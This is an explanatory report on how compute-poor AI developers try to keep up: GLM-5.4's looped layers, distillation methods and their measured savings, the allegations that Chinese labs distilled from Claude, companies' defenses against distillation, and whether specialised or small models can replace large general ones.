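The new idea in GLM-5.4 is to run some of its layers twice. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) explains that each token passes once through the first 26 layers, twice through the next 28 and once through the last 24. The model has 78 layers but does as much computation as one with 106, about 36 percent more, without extra parameters to store. Looped models like this usually do worse than ordinary ones when trained from scratch on the same budget, so Z.ai continued training the finished GLM-5 base model instead.

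Initially, the second pass overwrote the results of the first, and the numbers grew until later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. To fix this, Z.ai added a gate that controls how much each pass can change. A second full cache would have doubled the memory needed for long texts, so the second pass reuses most of the first one's cache and adds a window of only 128 tokens.

Z.ai's main evidence comes from a 30-billion-parameter model that it trained with and without the loop. The looped version used about 10 percent more training compute.

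| Test | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice test) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

These are good results for a small increase in compute, and the looped model's answers were also somewhat shorter. But Z.ai compared the looped model with an ordinary one of the same size, so the comparison can't show that looping makes a model equal to one three or four times larger. The baseline was also weak at mathematics, which left a lot of room for improvement. For GLM-5.4, Maier found only a chart in which the model beat GLM-5.3 in 51 percent of comparisons and lost in 23 percent, with no explanation of the tasks or the judging.

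Independent tests are few and informal. In 雷峰网's *实测GLM-5.4*, a review from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the testers preferred GLM-5.4 to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a night-time city scene, video effects and the layout of a game's controls. 钛媒体's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, from another Chinese site, TMTPost, is less favourable. GLM-5.4 made the most detailed 3D model of the Hanging Gardens of Babylon but took over two hours, while GPT-6.2 Sol finished in under 20 minutes. The reviewer suspected that Z.ai was short of compute and had limited the new model's speed. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle and got a picture about as good as GLM-5.3's.

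None of this tests the claim about size. The index from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, would be a better check, since most of the index now relies on private questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3, scored 46 in October. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported a score of 32 for GLM-5.3. If Z.ai is right, GLM-5.4 should score near 46.

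Even then, the loop might not be the reason. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reported an 11-point gain over GLM-5.1 on an earlier version of the index, with no change in model size. GLM-5.2 generated 65 percent more tokens per task, so some of the improvement came from using more compute to run the model. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of that version's gains to post-training. Outsiders will be able to measure the loop's effect properly if Z.ai releases the model's parameters, which it says it will do after more safety work.

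The loop is also an odd way to deal with a shortage of compute, because it saves the memory needed to store a larger model but adds arithmetic for every token. A three-trillion-parameter mixture of experts without the loop could have as many active parameters as GLM-5.4 and need less arithmetic.

### Do followers gain more than leaders?

The gap that matters is the ratio of effective compute. If C is physical compute and e is the efficiency of a developer's methods, the leader's advantage over the follower is

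(C_leader / C_follower) × (e_leader / e_follower).

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips needs methods ten times as efficient to make up the difference. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, the follower's methods must be 28 months ahead of the leader's.

None of the techniques from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai comes close to making up for fewer chips. The most impressive comparison is that training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta's model was dense, and five months before Meta released it, Google had announced that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek-V3 is. DeepSeek was far more efficient than one compute-rich company, but that doesn't mean it was ahead of the best ones.

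Followers also publish much of what they discover. Google can use DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods within months while keeping its own best methods secret. Looping spreads easily too. Three days before Z.ai's announcement, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times. A follower that wanted a lasting advantage would have to stop publishing, and would then lose some of the help it gets from other followers.

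Followers probably benefit most from algorithms that reduce the compute needed to serve a model, because a company with few chips can then take on customers it would otherwise turn away. But leaders also run short of compute, as Anthropic did when it had to ration use of its models.

Efficiency gains mostly help followers reach what leaders could do a year or two ago. They don't help followers more than leaders, and gains that grow with scale help leaders more. Followers also tend to use the compute they save to train larger models, as Amodei expected leaders to do. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, will have more than 3 trillion parameters and is expected in December, according to 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026).

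## What a follower gains from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It appeals to a follower because somebody else has already paid to build the teacher. How much a follower can learn depends partly on how much of the teacher's output it can see.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) points out that an image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. The classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. From the correct label alone, a smaller student model would learn only that the picture is a BMW, but if it is trained on all the probabilities,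 it also learns that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots.

A confident teacher's probabilities for the wrong labels are so close to zero that they hardly affect training, so Hinton and his co-authors softened them. The network calculates a raw score z_i for each label i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and gives a score of 10 to "2", 4 to "3" and 1 to "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 percent. At T = 5 they are 68, 21 and 11 percent, so the student can easily learn that this 2 looks a bit like a 3.

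Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

Loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(y, q₁).

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the higher temperature, y is the correct label and q₁ is the student's probabilities at T = 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p. Softening the probabilities weakens the first term's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T². A small w, which puts most of the weight on the teacher, usually worked best.

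On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 mistakes. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone and 74 when also trained on the large network's outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

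In a language model the labels are tokens, and the teacher provides a probability for every token that could come next.

### Learning from written answers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive text, but not the full token probabilities. A follower can still collect the teacher's answers and train a student to predict them token by token, as if they were ordinary text. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the usual method when the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude. Each answer carries less information than the probabilities would, but over many answers the student learns which tokens the teacher is more likely to produce, because those tokens appear more often.

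Early attempts were disappointing. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that student models could copy a teacher's style and confidence without matching its accuracy. This may help explain why people liked Koala so much that spring. Koala, trained partly on ChatGPT conversations, sounded like ChatGPT even when its answers were less accurate.

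Student models now learn much more from written answers, as the results from DeepSeek-R1 below show. One likely reason is that a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, so the student can learn how to solve problems as well as how to talk. In mathematics and programming, developers can also check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

However, a student model that makes an early mistake can end up in a situation that never appeared in the teacher's answers, and then make more mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions that a beginner rarely reaches.

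### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it. For each token x_t that the student writes, it receives the score

r_t = log p_teacher(x_t) − log p_student(x_t),

where both probabilities depend on everything written so far. If the student gave a token a 50 percent chance and the teacher would have given it 1 percent, the score is −3.9. If they agree, it is zero. Training to raise the average score is the same as reducing the "reverse KL divergence", a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on text that the student writes.

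Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt, which could be thousands of tokens long. In the chess comparison, this is like finding out only whether you won. On-policy distillation scores every token, like a coach marking every move. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a small student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan and treated the question only as arithmetic. The teacher model gave the worst scores to the tokens that started this wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which followed from what the student had already written.

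Alibaba's Qwen team tried both methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 55.0 to 67.6 percent. On-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment and estimated that on-policy distillation took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute needed to get the same improvement by training on more written answers. The estimate of a thirtieth includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

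A follower can't do this with GPT-5 or Claude, because it would need the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. It could instead ask the teacher to grade whole answers in words, or train another model to grade them. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a discriminator model to tell GPT-5's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers the discriminator mistook for GPT-5's.

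The results are less impressive than they sound, because the test of everyday questions, graded by GPT-4o, barely distinguishes a frontier model from a small one. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 and GPT-5 scored 51.7, but the student had already scored 50.0 before it learned anything from GPT-5. The comparison with ordinary training on written answers is more useful. Ordinary training raised the student's score only to 50.6, and it made the student worse on two of the three other sets of questions. The student trained this way also reused more of GPT-5's exact phrases, as one would expect from Gudibande and colleagues' finding.

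| Form of distillation | What the follower needs from the teacher | Possible through a paid API? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for every possible next token | No |
| Learning from written answers | Text, preferably with the reasoning | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the tokens that the student wrote | No, but the follower can use a substitute grader |

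Developers can use all three with their own models or with open-weight ones. Many now use on-policy distillation to combine several of their own models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different subjects and used them all to teach DeepSeek-V4. The specialists started from the same base model as the student and were no larger. Z.ai used an earlier version of GLM-5 to restore skills the model had lost during later training. So when a Chinese company reports that it used distillation, the teacher may well have been its own model.

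### How much compute it saves

The clearest measurements are of DeepSeek's own student models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained smaller models on R1's written answers, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table compares four of these students, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher.

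| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
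| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student did far better on AIME than the model of the same size trained by trial and error for over 10,000 steps. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but was not a better model overall. It scored 33.8 percent on a four-option science test, where guessing would get 25 percent, and about half as high as GPT-4o on a programming test.

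Epoch AI estimates that only about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the 6 × N × D rule, training the largest of these students on that many tokens took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself.

But Alibaba had already pre-trained the student. It trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. With distillation, this student didn't need a long course of reinforcement learning, but it still needed pre-training.

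Epoch AI also measured the saving by comparing the students' scores with those of ordinary models that had used more pre-training compute. By this measure, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. This large difference suggests that the students learned some skills much better than others.

Later tests support this. DeepSeek released its students in January 2025, a few weeks before that year's AIME. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.3 percent on the 2024 competition and 56.3 percent on the 2025 one. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B fell less, from 80.8 to 70.9 percent, though it came out after both competitions. On a test of following precise instructions, the student scored only 23.8 percent, against 37.3 percent for Qwen 3.

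Olmo 3 itself is better evidence about broad ability. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained this open model partly on other models' answers. Its researchers report that Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. The two models are the same size, so Olmo 3 also took about a sixth of the pre-training compute. In the researchers' comparison, the final version, Olmo 3.1, was ahead on seven of 16 tests and behind on nine, including those on science and general knowledge.

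Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the Olmo team also improved its data and methods. The saving also excludes the compute used to generate the data. Training took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, and cost about $2.75 million. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, mentions in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer, as well as donated cloud credits, to generate artificial training data. The chips were different, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but generating the data may have taken as much compute as training the model.

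A follower that buys answers from an American company avoids much of this, because the company's chips generate them. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". For a developer that has money but can't buy enough chips, API access is one of the few ways to get more compute.

Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are also evidence of savings of that size. If distillation made a follower's compute three times as effective, a tenfold gap would be equivalent to a 3.3-fold gap. With compute and efficiency each growing fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculation, the follower's delay would shrink from 10 months to about 5.

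That is probably too generous, because leaders distil as well, and can use internal models to teach the ones they sell. Lambert attributes much of the success of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which for a time was better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, to distillation from Opus. This also means that a student model can outperform its teacher. But a follower that uses only a rival's released models starts learning from them after the rival has finished them, and it still needs its own reinforcement learning to go further. Guo and colleagues expected that advancing beyond the present limits might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

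### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude to train their own models, in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June as well. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, puts the four companies together:

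| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning with tools, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |

All these counts come from Anthropic, as SCSP points out. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the limits have failed.

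The US government went further in September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory naming the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data. Osmonbekov reported that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

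The agencies list the American models that each company supposedly used. They write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the outputs of models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those two in August and September 2025, long after the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek published updates under both names, so the accusation could be true of the later versions, but it can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 in January 2025.

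*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese. Chinese government policy encourages distillation as a cheap way to put AI into factories, but does not direct companies to use American models.

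The review leaves little doubt that distillation is common and often done openly, but it doesn't measure how much distillation adds to the best Chinese models. The published examples are mostly small projects, and the researchers in Shanghai warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### How much Chinese progress depends on it

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

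Some companies' data is large enough to matter. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Olmo 3's comparable set of worked examples had 20 billion. Lambert thinks that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he calls DeepSeek's share negligible, which seems a little too dismissive. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as it takes to distil R1. They would have added little to the reasoning of a company that already had R1, but could have helped with a narrower skill.

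Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that people greatly exaggerate the importance of distillation. Millidge says a stronger model's answers give a model its first successes on a new kind of problem, but most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts because they don't show the model what it gets wrong. A developer without a stronger model to learn from could get the first successes by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training it on the attempts that succeed, though this takes more compute.

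DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, close to the final R1's 79.8, so the worked examples used to train R1 made little difference in competition mathematics. R1 was, however, much better at following instructions and editing code.

R1-Zero still had some American influence, because the web pages used to pre-train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but deny adding any on purpose. The result also depends on model size. When they tried the same method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Millidge's argument is therefore most convincing for large developers with strong base models, while a company that can only afford a small model may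 need to train on a stronger model's answers.

Distillation can also help with reinforcement learning. Millidge thinks the hard part is building enough varied tasks and reliable ways to check the results. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies used Claude to invent tens of thousands of tasks and to grade answers. If so, counting only the answers that a student model copied understates what the companies gained. But they would still have had to generate attempts at the tasks on their own chips, which takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

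By mid-2026 Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important, because reinforcement learning now accounted for more of a model's final ability. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes distillation as most useful when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Even then, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better.

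The US agencies write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have any effect. Moonshot released K3 in July, and for 18 days in June Fable 5 was not available to anyone. A few weeks would have been enough to add some examples late in post-training, but not to base the model on them. Without the agencies' evidence, Lambert's view is more plausible for most of K3's abilities.

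The timing of China's progress also fits badly with the claim that distillation is the core of it. SCSP measures the American lead with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. Its approximate values, read from a chart, are 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or soon after the campaigns began, which the agencies date to late 2024, and the gap then grew while the campaigns continued. Earlier distillation may have gone undetected, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP warns that the index can't separate Chinese engineering from copying.

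Chinese developers would also have other ways to get the same data. American companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge regards this as distillation from people and sees no reason why China couldn't build a similar industry, though it would be slower and more expensive than asking Claude. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than big technology companies with their own data.

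### How developers limit distillation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though. According to Interconnects, the companies hadn't taken action against smaller developers who broke these terms. The companies rely mainly on technical and commercial measures.

Withholding a model's reasoning is probably the most important defense against followers training on its answers. OpenAI doesn't show users o1's full reasoning, and Google hid Gemini's after initially showing it. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. Hiding it also hurts honest users, who can't check how the model reached an answer, and academics, some of whom had built early research on Gemini's reasoning.

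A developer can also restrict who uses its best models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and a company could keep a new model for selected customers or offer it only inside its own products. Interconnects doubts that any leading developer will stop selling API access, because too many businesses depend on it. Restricting access also means giving up sales, which is harder for a company that needs the revenue to pay for its next model.

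The goal of detection is to catch distillers without shutting out everyone else. One request for help with data analysis looks ordinary, but thousands of near-identical requests concentrated on one valuable skill look suspicious. Anthropic has trained classifiers to find such patterns and shares what it learns with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The three US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

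None of this stops anyone from learning from open-weight models, which provide both their reasoning and their probabilities. American developers use them too. Thinking Machines Lab started post-training its Inkling model with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The company could do this legally with a Chinese model, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it with GPT or Claude.

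## Can several smaller models replace one very large one?

Epoch AI points out that a student model needs far less compute to match its teacher at a few skills than at everything. A developer with few chips could therefore offer several models, each good at one thing. It could also use small general models for routine work, use a large model only for hard questions, or have a small model try each problem many times. These approaches differ from a mixture of experts, a single model whose parts are trained together.

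### Models trained for one field

Developers usually make a specialised model by training a finished general model further on material from one field. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) instead tested mixing chemistry, music or mathematical proofs into the training data from the start and repeating them 10 to 50 times. In the fields that least resemble ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat a general model with 3 billion. Training the smaller model on the same number of tokens takes a third of the compute. But the specialist material made up only a small fraction of the tokens, so a developer using this method still has to do a lot of general training.

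The savings look much larger in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a model with only 3 billion parameters from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. They had stronger models write several solutions to each training problem, threw out the wrong ones, trained the small model on the rest, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

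| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not published | 95.1 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

AIME has 30 questions, so VibeThinker's lead over Gemini amounts to less than one question, but even a close result is surprising for a model this small. It also did well on programming contests held in April and May 2026, after Google and Anthropic had released some of the models it was compared with. It passed 123 of 128 first attempts, against 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These are short, self-contained puzzles, though, and the model scored more than 20 points below Gemini on graduate-level science.

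*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) gives the cost of an earlier version with 1.5 billion parameters. Post-training took 3,900 chip-hours and cost $7,800, compared with $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1. The small model scored 74.4 on AIME 2025, and R1 scored 70.0. Neither cost includes pre-training. By the 6 × N × D rule, pre-training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens, the most that Alibaba used for its Qwen2.5 models, would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or over 100,000 hours on an H100. Sina Weibo avoided most of this expense by starting from existing open models, and it built the 3-billion-parameter version on one of Alibaba's.

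Long programming jobs have so far needed a much larger specialist model. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, describes one in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor started with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning inside a copy of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The table gives the scores Cursor reports, with each model developer's own figure in brackets where it differs.

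| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, it barely beat the score that Moonshot reports for the base model. CursorBench is closer to what customers want, although Cursor could have trained the model specifically to do well on it. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests, and has a much vaguer description. Public tests also leak into training data. Cursor therefore matched the frontier for its own customers, at a lower running cost, without pre-training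 a model.

### When a general model overtakes the specialist

A specialised model can go out of date quickly. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on data that was about half financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and it later beat Bloomberg's model on several standard tests of financial language without any special training in finance.

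Medicine is now having a similar argument. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions and cites the medical literature, estimates that 40 percent of American physicians use it. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better than tools of this kind, and an updated version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4 percent of medical licensing questions correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6 percent and its competitor UpToDate 88.4 percent. In realistic conversations about health, GPT scored 88.0 percent and OpenEvidence 62.6 percent.

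OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The main objections, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), were that the general models had probably been trained on the test questions and that other AI models had graded the answers. In response to their reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues had already added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors, with physicians as graders, and the general models won again.

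Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then found the opposite. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost slightly more than they won, and GPT-5.5 came last at −21 points. OpenEvidence helped design and run the data collection and paid the physicians, and the 620 main questions came from its users. On questions from a public test, its lead shrank to 14 points. GPT-5.5's short answers may have hurt its score, since physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Claude's and Gemini's answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's, so length can't explain why they lost.

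The two results are easier to reconcile if OpenEvidence's advantage comes mostly from finding and presenting good sources. Its biggest lead in Feng and colleagues' study, 39 points, was for source quality. A similar test in *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to draw conclusions from sets of medical studies. Google's MedGemma, a medical version of its open Gemma model, did better than ordinary Gemma when both worked from memory, but the difference largely disappeared when both could read relevant documents. A company with little compute might therefore gain more from a good search system than from training a medical model.

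Wider comparisons mostly favour general models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent and beat every specialised medical model. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), four science models averaged 25.0 percent, while 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent. But most specialised models are small, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of specialisation from the effect of size.

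Specialised training still helps a lot with medical images, which general models have probably seen much less of. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, compared MedGemma with Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model:

| Task | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Pathology slides | 71.6 | 42.7 |
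| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Written exam questions (MedQA) | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder written questions (MedXpertQA) | 25.7 | 43.1 |

The retina and pathology results probably overstate MedGemma's advantage, because Google trained it on other images from the same collections. Its lead was smaller but still substantial on the chest X-rays, which came from a collection not used in its training. It scored lower than Gemini on both sets of written questions, where Gemini could draw on much broader training text.

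### Small models for routine work

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the replies. Many of these calls are simple, such as choosing a tool, filling in a form or summarising a page. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, argues that companies waste money by sending them all to a large general model. It counts a model as small if it runs well on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

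The paper also explains how a company could switch to small models. The company would record its agent's calls to the large model, remove private data, sort the calls into recurring tasks and train a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A model that has learned only one output format is also less likely to break the software that reads its replies. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for complex reasoning, very long documents and judgements that affect safety.

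Much of the evidence in the Nvidia paper compares new small models with old large ones. SmolLM2, for example, has at most 1.7 billion parameters and matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. Such a model is useful to a company whose work hasn't changed in two years, but it isn't at today's frontier. The paper also acknowledges that a large provider can keep its chips busier by pooling requests from many customers. A model that is ten times cheaper to run loses that advantage if its chips are busy only a tenth as much of the time.

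OpenAI's "mini" models offer a better comparison, since the company releases them alongside larger models of the same generation. Judging by their speed, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists their scores on harder questions:

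| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6 | 91.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 24.8 | 16.7 |

The smaller model got about a third fewer questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a much bigger loss than on AIME. Epoch AI says that mini models often do worse when a task requires recalling a lot of facts. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may fit in a small number of parameters because a model can use the same few procedures on thousands of problems, whereas it has to store each unrelated fact separately. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits VibeThinker's strong mathematics and weaker science. It also suggests that search can supply some of the facts a small model lacks, provided the model can identify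 what to look up.

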